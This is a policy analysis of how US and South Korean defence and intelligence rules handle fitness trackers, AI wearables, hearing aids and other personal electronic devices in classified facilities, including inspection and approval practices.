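*Intelligence Community Update to Director of Central Intelligence (DCID) 6/9* (2005) replaced the earlier rules on electronic equipment in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, cited advances in technology and set standards for letting some devices in. The new rules, *Portable Electronic Devices in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, sort devices into vulnerability classes by what they can do, regardless of who owns them.

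| Vulnerability | What the device can do | Examples | Entry to a SCIF in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Neither records nor transmits | Calculators, receive-only pagers and radios, music players | Possible without changes |
| Medium | Records or transmits, but someone can physically disable the feature | Voice-only mobile phones, handheld organisers, devices with microphones | Possible after changes that reduce the risk to low |
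| High | Records or transmits, and current technology cannot adequately prevent it | Cameras, audio recorders, multi-function phones, anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Government and contractor devices only, for official business |

Any personal device, even a calculator, needed approval from the official responsible for the SCIF. The decision applied to every SCIF under that official, but it did not bind other agencies, so that one agency could not impose its risks on another.

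For the medium class, the feature had to be physically disabled, not just switched off in a menu. A sample table that accompanied the rules, *Portable Electronic Device (PED) Mitigation*, gives examples. Devices other than laptops needed their microphone wires cut or disabled. A laptop needed a plug in its external microphone socket, which disconnects the internal microphone. Metal tape at least 0.003 inches (about 0.08 mm) thick had to cover any infrared port completely. A simple mobile phone could come in only if its owner had switched it off and taken out the battery. Staff could play only commercially produced CDs.

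Agencies that admitted medium or high devices also had to run a formal programme. Staff needed approval and yearly training, and had to sign an agreement that the government could seize the device for forensic examination and would not pay for any damage.

Physical methods such as removing the battery or cutting the microphone wires are easy to check, because anyone can see that a phone has no battery in it. But they only work on devices the owner can open. Most phones, earbuds and AI glasses are now sealed, and a recording pendant is useless once its microphone wires are cut. Bluetooth alone would put nearly every AI wearable in the high class, for which private owners could not get approval.

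The 2005 rules banned all personal devices from SCIFs outside the United States, on the ground that the risk there was higher. They did not explain why, but a foreign intelligence service has more chances to tamper with a device in its own country, for example in a hotel room or through the local phone network. Government and contractor devices could still enter if the mission required it and the official judged the risk low.

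The 2021 SCIF specifications, the *ICD/ICS 705 Tech Spec*, keep most of this, including the ban on personal devices in SCIFs abroad, but now call the classes risk levels. If someone takes a device abroad and leaves it unattended, it can never enter a SCIF again. This rule would apply to smart glasses that a traveller left in a hotel room overnight.

Both versions list "language translators" as a low-risk example, beside calculators and spell checkers, but the example is out of date. In 2005 this would have meant a pocket dictionary with a keypad. Today a traveller is more likely to use earbuds or glasses that listen to the other person and may send the speech to a company's servers for translation. The definition still excludes these because low-risk devices cannot record or transmit, but an officer who read only the example would allow them into the room.

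### How fitness bands got in

The 2005 classes did not suit fitness bands, because a band's Bluetooth transmitter put it in the same class as a video camera, even though a band that counts steps cannot pick up a conversation. *How the Spies Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Fitbit* (McLaughlin, 2018) describes an argument over the bands that lasted for years in the intelligence agencies.

The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) were the first to decide which personal devices could enter classified rooms in their own buildings. The NSA sent its message on this in December 2014. Navy and Marine Corps documents date the DIA's policy to May 2014, while a later Pentagon report gives 26 January 2015. The policy's serial number, U-15-0001, fits the later date, although the DIA may have reissued an earlier text.

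In September 2015 the U.S. Navy's *Cyber Hygiene Authorization to Use Personal Wearable Fitness Devices* extended permission for these devices to Navy spaces in the United States that held collateral classified information, but not to SCIFs. It named Fitbit, Jawbone Up and Nike Fuel Band as examples, but staff had to judge a device by its features. The Navy allowed motion sensors, heart monitoring, Bluetooth and GPS reception, but not cameras, microphones, Wi-Fi or mobile-network connections.

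Six months later Ray Mabus, the Navy secretary, issued a broader rule, the Department of the Navy's *Acceptable Use of Authorized Personal Portable Electronic Devices* (2016). It covered every kind of personal device and based permission on "device capability", so it no longer mattered whether a device was sold for fitness. Mabus also banned removable storage and any radio stronger than 100 milliwatts, about the most an ordinary Bluetooth device uses. Commanders could enforce the rule with spot checks and searches.

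### The April 2016 memo, criterion by criterion

The Department of Defense's *Guidance for Introduction and Use of Wearable Fitness Devices* allows personal fitness devices in spaces accredited up to Top Secret collateral. Terry Halvorsen, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued it with a department-wide memo on 21 April 2016.

The device must be on sale in the US or in a military shop, and its maker must market it mainly as a fitness or sleep device. The marketing requirement brought back the test of purpose that Mabus had dropped a month earlier. The device must also meet the Federal Communications Commission's Class B limits on stray radio noise, which apply to home electronics.

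A personal device that contains a camera or a microphone may not enter a classified room. A mute button does not help, because the memo excludes any device that can record sound or images.

By contrast, the memo allows a device to have wireless connections, but the wearer must turn off Wi-Fi, mobile data and any others except Bluetooth. A device on which this is impossible must stay outside.

The wearer may not connect the device to a government computer, even to charge it, and must leave charging cables and USB accessories outside. The device must not synchronise with anything in or near the classified space, so the wearer must also disable synchronisation on the paired phone in a locker outside. The Pentagon recommends turning the phone off completely. The device may receive software updates only from its vendor.

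The wearer needs a clearance at least as high as the room's level, so an escorted visitor without clearance cannot bring in a band that their host is allowed to wear. Anyone who brings one in consents to inspection, technical evaluation if necessary, and monitoring of the signals it emits.

The memo does not apply to SCIFs or SAPFs. Halvorsen had no authority over SCIFs and referred their staff to the intelligence agencies' policies. In collateral spaces, a local security official could also keep a ban if another agency or a foreign partner wanted one for its material, or if the work supported clandestine operations.

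The memo gives blanket approval to devices that meet the criteria, according to an FAQ that the Pentagon updated in August 2016. Other devices can enter only if they are approved through the normal process, in which a local official can accept the risk.

### Why Bluetooth stayed on and smartwatches stayed out

In the answers, the Department of Defense explained that it had allowed Bluetooth bands in Top Secret rooms as a risk decision, based on NSA and DIA policies that allowed Bluetooth even in SCIFs. It gave no technical reason. The likely reasons are that many bands offer no way to turn Bluetooth off, the signal is weak, and a band without a microphone has little to send except heart rate and movement.

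The Bluetooth exception is safe only because microphones are banned. Bluetooth can easily carry compressed speech, so a band with a microphone could send a meeting's audio to any paired phone within range. The only safeguard would be the rule against synchronising, which depends on the wearer having changed a setting on a phone that nobody in the room can see.

The Pentagon said the memo did not cover smartwatches because they often have mobile-network connections, cameras and microphones as well as fitness functions. A watch that met every criterion would still qualify, and a local official could approve one that did not if it served the mission.

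The Pentagon also declined to publish a list of approved models, explaining that fitness devices were changing even faster than phones. It would instead set minimum technical requirements and leave any stricter ban to local commands. This was reasonable for a department with bases worldwide, but it meant that somebody at each base had to find out what each band contained.

### The services and the wing that refused

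The Marine Corps adopted the memo in May 2016 and tightened it. Its *Authorization for Personal Wearable Fitness Devices (PWFD) in Marine Corps Facilities* (2016) allows the bands in Marine Corps collateral spaces worldwide but excludes any device with Wi-Fi or a mobile-network connection. Under this policy, "merely disabling" a camera or mobile connection is not sufficient. A guard cannot see whether a band's Wi-Fi is off, but can look up whether the model has Wi-Fi.

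The Air Force's version led the 108th Wing in New Jersey to keep its ban on trackers. Neumann, who managed operational security there, said in June 2016 that it would be impractical to check that every tracker had only the permitted features. He also said that nobody could verify whether wearers had bought their trackers or received them from a friend or relative, as the Air Force required. Trackers won in a contest or received in a promotion were not allowed, presumably because an adversary could hand out doctored ones as prizes.

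The rule about gifts shows that a base can check only so much, but inspection is more feasible than Neumann suggests. Suppose 300 people wear trackers and each inspection takes ten minutes. Inspecting every tracker takes 50 hours, and another 50 after every software update. If there are only 20 models among them, an officer could spend an hour researching each model and finish in 20 hours. The base could then post a list of accepted models beside the door and keep anything else outside. This is again a list of products, but a short local list of permitted models is much easier to maintain than a list of every forbidden one.

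The Committee on National Security Systems' national policy, *Use of Mobile Devices within Secure Spaces* (2017), lets officials decide whether to allow a single product or a whole class of products, such as wearable fitness devices. They must first consult specialists in hidden listening devices and stray signals, and they must accept in writing any risk they do not reduce.

### The Pentagon's 2018 restriction and a stricter agency

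In January 2018, the Strava map put fitness trackers in the news, and Defence Secretary Jim Mattis's review of personal devices in the Pentagon became public. According to Stars and Stripes' *Mattis won't ban cellphones from Pentagon*, he mainly worried that people would record sensitive information on their own devices and carry it out of secure rooms. Officials considered banning personal devices from the whole building, but a ban would have been hard to organise and enforce among more than 25,000 people.

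The memo of 22 May 2018 was narrower, covering secure spaces in the Pentagon and its supporting facilities in Arlington County, Virginia, according to Defense One's *DOD tightens rules on personal mobile devices*. Staff, contractors and visitors had to switch off their phones and leave them in lockers outside. Anyone who broke the rule could lose a clearance or be fined, and the Pentagon could inspect a phone found inside for photos and recordings. According to the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new cellphone restrictions* (2018), senior officials could get exceptions for government devices with the camera, microphone and wireless functions disabled, but nobody could get one for a personal phone.

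In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new restrictions on cell phones*, Garry Reid, the Pentagon's director for defence intelligence, defends the memo by pointing to the devices' cameras and recording capabilities. He argues that most such devices should never get near a classified workspace. Fitness trackers could stay if they had no camera, microphone, Wi-Fi or mobile-network connection.

The 2016 memo had also accepted GPS in fitness bands. The Pentagon reversed this for operational areas with its August 2018 order on location features, which covered fitness aids among other devices (Garamone, 2018).

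The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, went further in its own spaces in September 2019. Its *Portable electronic devices not allowed in areas approved for classified material* (2019) bars personal phones, laptops and smartwatches, along with fitness trackers that have storage, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. That covers practically every tracker on sale, since a tracker has to store its step count. The agency also lets the host of a sensitive but unclassified meeting ban personal devices if the host puts up a sign and provides storage outside, which is a useful precedent for meetings about CUI.

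| Rule | Must it be a fitness device? | Wi-Fi or mobile network | Bluetooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, September 2015 | Yes | Banned | Allowed |
| Department of the Navy, March 2016 | No | Banned | Allowed, with a limit on radio power |
| Pentagon memo, April 2016 | Yes | Allowed if switched off | Allowed |
| Marine Corps, May 2016 | Yes | Banned, even if switched off | Allowed |
| Pentagon building, May 2018 | Yes | Banned | Not among the banned features |
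| Defense Logistics Agency, September 2019 | No tracker with storage or wireless qualifies | Banned | Banned |

All six rules exclude personal devices with microphones or cameras, apart from medical exceptions, although the last does so by excluding nearly every device.

### Which rules apply in 2026

The April 2016 memo probably still applies, because the Department of Defense's report to Congress, *Use of Fitness Wearables to Measure and Promote Readiness* (July 2023), described it in the present tense as authorising certain bands in collateral spaces. The Navy and Marine Corps messages remain in effect until a later order cancels or replaces them. The 2021 specifications apply to SCIFs, along with the accrediting agency's policies.

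Inspectors using the Pentagon's *Traditional Security Checklist* (STIG Viewer, 2025), dated 4 December 2025, look for unauthorised wireless devices. The checklist refers them to a 2004 directive on commercial wireless devices and a national instruction on mobile devices in secure spaces.

Daily practice seems to be stricter than the memo. DefenseScoop reported in early 2026 that classified spaces across the military generally prohibit phones, smartwatches and fitness trackers. DefenseScoop may have simplified the rules, but the memo also lets local officials be stricter, and many have probably followed the 108th Wing in doing so. Someone who wears an approved band at one base should therefore ask again at the next. The Air Force's smart glasses rule governs what people wear in uniform, so it does not change these restrictions.

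A complete ban on wearables would also conflict with the Pentagon's own plans. The Defense Health Agency expected to spend about $337 million on six programmes involving wearables between 2021 and 2027. In one demonstration, more than 10,000 people wore Garmin watches and Oura rings to detect early signs of infection, and the organisers had to consider whether participants could wear them inside military buildings. The 2023 report nevertheless warns that any ability to capture data from the surroundings poses a significant risk, and that the department must allow only fitness wearables that lack this ability. That would permit a heart-rate sensor, which measures only the wearer, but not a microphone, which picks up speech from everyone in the room.

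### Five devices against the 2016 criteria

The 2016 memo predates almost all AI wearables, but its criteria are still clear enough to decide whether most of them may enter a classified room. The table is based on typical products of each kind.

| Device | Sold mainly for fitness or sleep | No camera | No microphone | Wireless off, except Bluetooth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fitness band | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Approved |
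| Smartwatch | Usually fails | Usually passes | Fail | Pass if the wearer switches it off | Fails on microphone and usually on purpose |
| AI glasses | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends on the model | Fails on purpose, camera and microphone |
| Recording pendant | Fail | Pass | Fail | Usually passes | Fails on purpose and microphone |
| Screenless band with a voice coach | Pass | Pass | Depends on where the microphone is | Pass if the wearer switches it off | Fails if the band has a microphone |

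The basic band still has to meet the rules on clearance, updates and synchronisation. Meta's camera-free glasses fail on purpose and microphone.

A fitness band with an AI voice coach is the hardest case. It may look just like an approved band, but the wearer can ask the coach about last night's sleep. If the band has a microphone, it fails for that reason alone. If the coach listens through the wearer's phone, the band passes, because the phone stays in the locker. Two bands with the same advertising could therefore get opposite answers, and neither has a screen or visible lens to help a guard tell them apart.

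Every device in the table that fails the purpose test also fails the microphone test, so the purpose test makes no difference for these five. It does exclude some devices without a microphone, such as a ring that its maker sells for contactless payments, which Mabus's rule would have allowed if it met the other conditions. The purpose test is easier for staff, who can tell whether they bought something for exercise but may not know what is inside it. The danger is that they remember only this test. Someone who has learned that fitness bands are allowed may never check whether a particular band has a microphone, and some sleep trackers use one to detect snoring.

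### Updates, appearances and data outside the device

The Pentagon memo is weak on software updates. It requires them to come from the vendor, which keeps out tampered software and apps from unknown developers, but it does not limit what features they may add. The Navy and Marine Corps rules allow only updates that add no prohibited feature, and they also forbid third-party apps.

Even the stricter wording is hard to apply. A software update can start using a microphone that the device already had. For example, a band that used its microphone only to measure background noise could become a voice assistant after an update. The memo excludes the band from the start if anyone knows about the microphone, so the officer has to check what hardware the device contains, regardless of what its current software does. Mabus's rule told commanders to check a device's radio power using Federal Communications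 Commission data. The commission's public files often also include photographs of the opened device, which can help to show whether it has a microphone.

Updates matter more where the organisation has approved an exception. An update could restore the listening functions on a government-owned pair of glasses that was approved with those functions turned off. The approval should therefore name the model and the software version, and lapse when either changes. The 2005 rules already required exceptions to be in writing and for a limited period.

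Judging what a device can do from its appearance is becoming harder. In October 2026 South Korea's defence ministry told all military units to tighten checks on smart wearables from 1 November. The Korea Times' *Military toughens screening of smart wearables amid scrutiny over AI cheating* (2026) reports that guards must X-ray eyeglasses or inspect the frames and arms for tiny cameras and charging ports. If a pair looks suspicious, they check its serial number, model and charging specifications, and look for buttons and speakers. The ministry knew of no violations by mid-November, but two weeks is too short to tell whether the checks work.

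A guard can check glasses for a charging port, since ordinary glasses do not need electricity. This takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of brands. Glasses that charge only in their case may have metal contacts that are harder to see than a port. The check does not work for wristbands, because approved ones need charging too, so a list of permitted models helps most there.

The criteria were also written to control what a device does inside the room, but an AI service can learn things afterwards. For example, a band records a raised heart rate at three o'clock and synchronises after the wearer leaves the building. That evening, its voice coach points out the peak and asks whether the day was stressful. The wearer may then explain what happened to a company that has no approval to hear it. No inspection of the band would prevent this, so the briefing for staff who wear one should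 tell them not to discuss work with its coach.

Consent to inspect a device has a similar gap. In 2005, an examiner who seized a voice recorder could expect to find the recording on it. An AI pendant may send the audio to its vendor and delete its own copy within minutes of leaving the room, so finding no audio on it proves little. The user agreement for any approved AI wearable should therefore also cover the linked phone app and vendor account, and require the owner to help retrieve and delete any data stored there.

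## Allowing necessary microphones: headsets, webcams and hearing aids

Some people cannot do their jobs without a microphone. An officer in a classified building may need a headset for an unclassified video call, and an analyst with hearing loss needs hearing aids to follow any conversation. In June 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo on headsets and webcams, after many unauthorised microphones had appeared on unclassified computers in the preceding months. The pandemic had moved meetings online, and most webcams have a built-in microphone, so many of these microphones probably arrived without anyone meaning to break a rule.

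A microphone can do more harm on an unclassified computer than on a classified one, because the classified computer connects only to networks approved for secrets, while the unclassified one on the same desk is usually connected to the internet.

### Why a mute button did not count

The memo sets its rules by type of space, so a security officer has to know how a room is accredited before choosing a headset for it. A microphone is physically disabled if its hardware cannot pick up sound, whatever the software does. A push-to-talk microphone works only while the user holds down a switch. A positive disconnect device breaks the connection between the equipment and the computer. Webcams also need a timer of at most 75 minutes.

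The timer is for devices that people forget to turn off. If someone finishes a call at five on a Friday and leaves the webcam running, it could stay live for 63 hours, until eight on Monday. The 75-minute timer turns it off by a quarter past six, and is long enough for an hour's meeting that overruns a little.

Muting in software does not count as disabling a microphone, because the microphone keeps working. The mute button in a calling program only stops that program from sending sound to the other participants. Other programs on the same laptop can still listen, so a transcriber that records on the laptop, without joining the call as a bot, may keep recording someone who believes they are muted. Muting the microphone for the whole computer is more effective, but an intruder or a software update can undo it.

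AI assistants make this old rule more useful. An IT department might turn off the voice assistant on the computers in a secure space, and a vendor update might later turn it on again with a wake word. Nobody in the room would see any difference, but if a technician had removed the microphones, the assistant would pick up no sound. Push-to-talk also rules out wake words.

The switch must physically disconnect the microphone. On some headsets, the button may only send a mute command to the computer. An officer can check for this by releasing the button, making a recording with a different program and listening for sound. A silent recording is a good sign but not proof, because software inside the headset may be doing the muting, so a technician should examine one headset of each model.

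Push-to-talk does not protect anything said near the microphone while the user holds the switch down. The microphone may pick up a colleague at the next desk discussing something classified, and those words go wherever the call goes, including to any transcriber the host has admitted.

### Phones that the military's own software must silence

Nobody can fit a hardware switch to every soldier's personal phone, so South Korea's military uses an app instead. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* confirms that the app controls phone cameras. ITC.ua's *Apple no, Samsung can* reports that it can also restrict the microphone, Wi-Fi and USB functions, but that Apple lets outside apps control only the camera.

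In April 2024 the Korea Herald reported that South Korea's military would ban iPhones from its buildings. Security Boulevard's *South Korean iPhone Ban* (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of an internal announcement. From 1 June the ban would cover any device that can record voices and does not let third-party apps control its built-in functions, such as iPhones. Android phones, mostly made by Samsung, would still be allowed.

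The Herald relied on anonymous officers, and accounts differ on how far the decision had gone. NDTV's *Explained* reported that the military was still considering a ban across all its forces, although the air force had already issued a directive on 11 April. The wider ban is best treated as reported but unconfirmed.

AppleInsider's *iPhone isn't secure enough for the South Korea military, but Android is* casts doubt on the technical reason for the rule. It says there are ways to prevent audio recording on an iPhone and suggests that the weakness may lie in the military's app, which dates from 2013 and became compulsory for all personnel in 2021. If so, the rule allowed or banned phones according to whether one old app could control them.

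The reported test, whether the organisation itself can switch off the microphone, still has some merit because it accounts for new phone features better than a list of brands does. ITC.ua reports that discussion of a ban began in September 2023, after the operator SK Telecom introduced call recording for iPhones through its own app, which gave phones that soldiers already owned a way to record. But the organisation can switch off the microphone only while the phone maker allows it, and a guard cannot see whether the app that blocks the microphone is working. The test may be good enough for a barracks, though leaving phones in a locker outside is safer for a classified room.

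### Hearing aids at the NSA

Physical controls that disable the microphone are unsuitable for hearing aids, which need it to work. The problem grew in 2019, when manufacturers began to add hands-free calling. The aid's microphone picks up the wearer's voice and sends it to a phone over Bluetooth, whereas many earlier models could only receive sound that way. NSA's *Agency, Audiologist Solve Hearing Aid Security Concern* (2024) reports that the agency's security staff tested the new aids and concluded that they would bring a wireless microphone into a SCIF.

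The NSA began refusing some hearing aids. An audiologist at the Walter Reed military hospital noticed that many of her patients were returning new aids because they could not wear them at work, and contacted the agency. Its researchers found the aids hard to assess because most of the technical information is proprietary, but she had connections at the six major manufacturers. One manufacturer offered software that lets only an audiologist deactivate two-way audio. With it deactivated, the wearer can still stream sound into the aid, but the aid sends nothing out. In early 2023 the NSA announced that it would accept that company's aids after its usual approval process.

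The NSA had therefore accepted a software control, which the Pentagon memo had ruled out for computers. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if what matters is who can reverse the control. Anyone at the keyboard can unmute a computer, and so can many programs, but presumably only a clinic can change the hearing aid's setting. The arrangement still depends on trusting the manufacturer, which writes the software lock and every later update.

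Other manufacturers have followed. *Hearing technology for high-security environments* (Spisak, 2026), written by a marketing manager at the hearing aid maker Phonak, explains that audiologists can now disable the wireless functions of Phonak's latest aids in the firmware, the software built into the device. Phonak calls this configuration "SCIF-compliant", but no manufacturer can approve its own product for a SCIF, so the label is only a reason to expect a quick review. Spisak tells audiologists to coordinate with the patient's security officer where necessary and to document what they have done.

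### Breast pumps and flight mode

Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighter wings, had an easier decision because a breast pump does not need a microphone. Its memos, collected in *Approval of Bluetooth Capable Breast Pumps in ACC SCIFs & SAPFs* (2021), cover small battery-powered pumps that fit under clothing, let a mother stay at her workstation and work without an active Bluetooth connection.

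A local security official must confirm that Bluetooth is the pump's only technical capability of concern, and the equal employment office must accept the pump as a reasonable accommodation (an adjustment that lets someone with a medical need do the job). The mother signs a user agreement that lasts only for the nursing period, and she may not pair the pump with a phone inside the SCIF. The command's general also told security teams to refer any doubtful case to headquarters before refusing it. This reversed the usual practice, in which security offices need more authority to approve something than to refuse it.

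Sandia National Laboratories' *Medically Necessary Devices* sets a general rule for the nuclear weapons laboratory's limited areas, where staff handle classified information. Staff may not use a medical device there if it can record or transmit sound or video, unless they can disable that ability. Switching to flight mode or disabling every microphone meets this requirement, but a hearing aid does not work with its microphones off, so only flight mode is practical for someone who relies on one.

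| | Air Combat Command, breast pumps | NSA, hearing aids | Sandia, hearing aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | None allowed | Stays on | Stays on if wireless is off |
| Bluetooth | Allowed, but not paired with a phone inside | Receives sound but cannot send it | Off |
| Who can restore the link | The wearer | Presumably only an audiologist | The wearer, if flight mode is the control |
| Limit on the approval | Ends with the nursing period | Depends on the agency's approval process | Vaults need their owner's approval as well |

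Sandia blocks more signals than the NSA, but it relies on the wearer to switch them off every morning. Someone who takes a call in the car park at lunch may forget to turn flight mode back on. An audiologist's lock needs no daily step, so it seems the better control for a device people wear all day.

Flight mode also doesn't stop a device from storing data. Sandia requires staff to disable recording but allows a medical device's data storage to stay on. This makes sense for most devices, such as glucose monitors, which have to store their readings. But transcripts take up very little memory, so a hearing aid that could transcribe by itself could easily carry a record of a day's meetings out of the building. An officer reviewing an AI hearing aid should ask what it stores, even if its radio is off.

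Neither rule extends the medical exception to every accessory. Sandia excludes peripherals that pair with a necessary device but are not necessary themselves. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Sandia, treats phones the same way, according to a passage quoted in ATARC's *The Future of Secure Work* (2024), a paper by a working group on government technology. A wearer may therefore bring in a hearing aid but must leave the phone that controls it outside.

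### How the 2024 directive handles a request

Until 2024 each intelligence agency evaluated medical devices in its own way. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2024), an audit for Congress, examined ten agencies. One kept a list of more than 4,000 approved assistive and medical devices, while another had no list and judged each request separately. At a third, officials in a field office did not know about the approved list that headquarters staff described. Officials at seven of the ten said these differences made it hard for staff with devices to work elsewhere, which could make them miss meetings, temporary postings and promotion.

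On 26 April 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive 124, *Electronic Medical Devices*. It applies to sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) in all three branches of the US government and commits the intelligence agencies to making "every reasonable effort" to let people use medical devices there. To qualify, a device must be able to acquire, send, receive or store data, and the Food and Drug Administration must have cleared or approved it. Fitness bands do not qualify, but an agency may approve one as an accommodation or on a medical provider's written recommendation.

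At least two officials must review each request, including one from security and one who knows about accessibility, for example from human resources or medical services. An IT specialist may join them. The reviewers consider the effect on the user and the mission, what the device can do, what protections the SCIF already has, and whether another agency has approved the same device. They must answer within 30 calendar days, or sooner if the request is urgent, such as after surgery.

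An approval lasts for at least a year unless the wearer needs the device only for a short time. The written approval lists the rooms it covers, any restrictions and the date it ends. Other agencies should accept it as far as practical, and an agency should try to approve a device for all its SCIFs around Washington at once. If the risk is too great, the agency refuses in writing, with reasons that a person without technical knowledge can follow and unclassified information that the wearer can show a doctor.

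The wearer can appeal once. The agency's head, or a senior official from an office that took no part in the first decision, must decide the appeal within 15 calendar days. Someone who appeals on the day of refusal could therefore wait 45 days in all.

ICD 124 appears to remain in force without amendment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* gives only its original date, although it records that ODNI withdrew the directive on diversity and accessibility in January 2025 and amended the one on employing people with disabilities in March 2025. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists ICD 124, with a note that the agencies' policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

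The administration of ICD 124 looks less secure than its text. The directive is administered by the intelligence agencies' chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, who also co-chairs the board that compares the agencies' lists of approved and refused devices. It is doubtful that this post survives in the same form now that the diversity directive has been withdrawn. In May 2024 ODNI told GAO that it planned further standards on how to evaluate devices and share approvals, so a security officer should check whether any were issued. The duty to accommodate staff with disabilities comes from the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, so it applies whatever happens to the post or the standards.

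### When an approved hearing aid learns to transcribe

Suppose an intelligence analyst has two-year approval to wear her hearing aids in a SCIF, and an audiologist has locked off their two-way audio. Five months later, the manufacturer releases an update that adds live translation. The aids can now send nearby speech to her phone, where an app passes it to a cloud service. The service returns a translation in her ear and a transcript on the phone's screen.

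Under paragraph E.1.a(2) of ICD 124, the user must submit a new request, and receive approval, for any change in the capabilities of an approved device. Paragraph F.3, in the section on appeals, repeats this requirement with the weaker verb "should". Paragraph E.3.a(6) also requires the agency to re-evaluate a device if it determines that the security risk has changed, but this helps only if somebody tells the agency about an update.

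Analysts are responsible for noticing when an updated device needs approval, and they may miss this. Joe K, an NSA employee, had always worn an analogue hearing aid to work and did not realise that his new one needed approval until a colleague asked him about the process. He said that people put on hearing aids as they put on glasses, without thinking about the technology.

Her audiologist would know if the update came through the clinic, but an update installed from her phone might bypass the clinic. The hearing aids would look the same to a guard. The manufacturer is the only party sure to know what the update does, and ICD 124 places no duty on manufacturers. An agency could close this gap by writing purchasing contracts that require notice of any new feature that captures, stores or sends sound.

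The manufacturer could also add the new feature to the phone app without changing the software in the hearing aids. The analyst could then sincerely say that her approved device had not changed. The written approval should therefore treat the aids, the app and the cloud service as one device.

The translation feature cannot send audio out of the SCIF as long as the lock on two-way audio holds. If the update resets the lock, the distance to her phone matters. Air Combat Command gives a range of about 10 metres for common low-power Bluetooth, so a phone in a locker beside the door might be close enough to connect unless the walls block the signal. Turning the phone off prevents this. Her audiologist should also check the lock after every update.

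Read strictly, the directive bars the analyst from wearing the updated aids in the SCIF until she has a new approval, which can take 30 days. Anyone facing a month at work without their hearing aids has a good reason not to report an update, or to refuse all updates, including security fixes. Under ICD 124, agencies need only "strive" to help people while they wait. According to Pasqualoni's *MedPED Overview* (2025), Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, has staff and visitors work outside its secure areas until they have approval or a suitable device. This protects the laboratory but still penalises people who report updates.

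It would be better to let the analyst keep wearing her hearing aids during the review if her audiologist confirms that two-way audio is still off. The directive seems to allow this, since an agency's head may accept the risk of a device in writing. The IT specialist should take part in the review whenever a device has a companion app, because it is difficult to determine where the app sends the sound.

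### What the exceptions gain and what they risk

One reason to make exceptions is that agencies already employ people with hearing loss. The NSA has thousands of staff with diagnosed or undiagnosed hearing loss, some of whom listen to recordings and translate them. Spisak notes that more than 1.5 million US veterans receive disability compensation for hearing loss. Veterans are an obvious group for defence employers to recruit from, and many have already worked with classified information.

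ATARC argues that banning medical devices shuts out an organisation's most experienced people and exposes it to legal liability. It quotes a 2020 Virginia Tech study on implanted devices, which concluded that the intelligence agencies cannot meet their security requirements by refusing to employ people who depend on such devices. ATARC's members wrote the paper to help officials approve devices, so it is not a neutral source, but the staffing argument doesn't depend on their support for approval. A refusal can also do the most harm to those with the least protection. At Los Alamos, a subcontractor whose device fails the review must personally supply an approved one, or the employer must replace that person with someone who can enter.

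However, every exception adds a microphone, and manufacturers keep changing what these devices can do. Officials at eight of the ten agencies told GAO that the technology was constantly changing. One agency had learned to manage ordinary Bluetooth hearing aids, then had to start again with Bluetooth Low Energy, a newer version. ATARC, by contrast, lists Bluetooth Low Energy among the measures that reduce risk. The agency's caution seems justified because, although the signal's low power probably makes interception harder, it can still carry speech to a nearby phone.

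Checking updates would also take considerable work. Assuming each of the 4,000 devices on one agency's list received two updates a year and each update took ten minutes to check, the agency would need about 1,330 hours a year, or 33 working weeks for one person. A large agency could staff that, but a contractor with one part-time security officer could not, and would depend on other agencies' lists.

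Most of the conflict disappears if the agency approves functions instead of whole products. A person with hearing loss needs the microphone, the amplifier and whatever processing makes speech clearer, but does not need the aid to answer phone calls inside a SCIF. AI that only cleans up sound inside the aid poses no leakage risk, so an officer who refuses every device marketed as AI will turn away some of the best ones. However, a deaf employee may need a transcript of what people say, and in that case the agency cannot block the risky function without removing the accommodation.

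### Captions as an accommodation

There is little public evidence of AI captioning being used as a disability accommodation in classified rooms. The closest example is in GAO's audit, where one agency was testing talk-to-text tablets for use throughout its SCIFs so that deaf and hard-of-hearing staff could talk with colleagues. Like meeting transcribers, these tablets turn speech into text. Other agencies have relied on human interpreters working over secure video links.

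A captioning tablet would probably not count as a medical device under ICD 124, since the Food and Drug Administration does not normally clear general transcription programs. A request to use one would go through the ordinary disability accommodation process at the user's agency, where the user cannot rely on the directive's 30-day limit or on other agencies accepting the result. A tablet that sent speech to a commercial cloud could not be used to caption classified conversations. But speech recognition can run locally, so an agency could own the tablet, remove its radios, delete the captions after each conversation and keep the tablet in the room.

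An employer that refuses a commercial captioning service should have a tablet like this ready before anyone asks. Otherwise a deaf employee must either miss what is said in a meeting or caption it on a phone, and a colleague may well help them do so.

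## Detecting unauthorised devices and responding to a leak

Someone who captions a meeting on a phone or forgets to take off AI glasses in a classified room breaks the rules without meaning harm. A colleague, guard or sensor has to detect the device. If it has already sent speech to its vendor, the security officer also has to find out where the speech went.

### Signs, lockers and searches

A sign at the door only works if people recognise their own device on it. In May 2026 Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida replaced a sign from April 2011 with *Classified Processing Area* (2026), which bars personal electronic devices and gives smartphones, iPods and digital picture frames as examples. The general wording covers AI glasses and recording pendants, but a visitor wearing one could read the whole sign without thinking of it. It would be better to ask visitors whether anything they are wearing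 or carrying can record or transmit, and to show pictures of glasses, a pendant and a wristband.

People also need somewhere to leave their devices. A tender on BidNet Direct describes phone lockers in the entrance of one sensitive building as essential. Lockers should also have room for a glasses case.

Searches find some of the devices that signs fail to keep out. Sheppard AFB (2026), a memo from the commander of an Air Force base in Texas, sets out random inspections for rooms that hold a lot of classified material. Staff close every entrance but one. Two inspectors check people while a third watches the queue. Everyone hands over an identity card, takes off coats and hats, opens bags and turns out their pockets. The inspectors never touch anyone. If they find a banned device on someone entering, they record it and the owner can then store it outside. If the person is leaving, the inspectors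 keep the device and call the security police, presumably because it has already been in the room.

The instructions cover bags, papers, pockets and outer clothing but not eyewear, so an inspector could follow them exactly and still miss a pair of AI glasses. Checking glasses for a charging port, as South Korean guards now do, would take a few more seconds.

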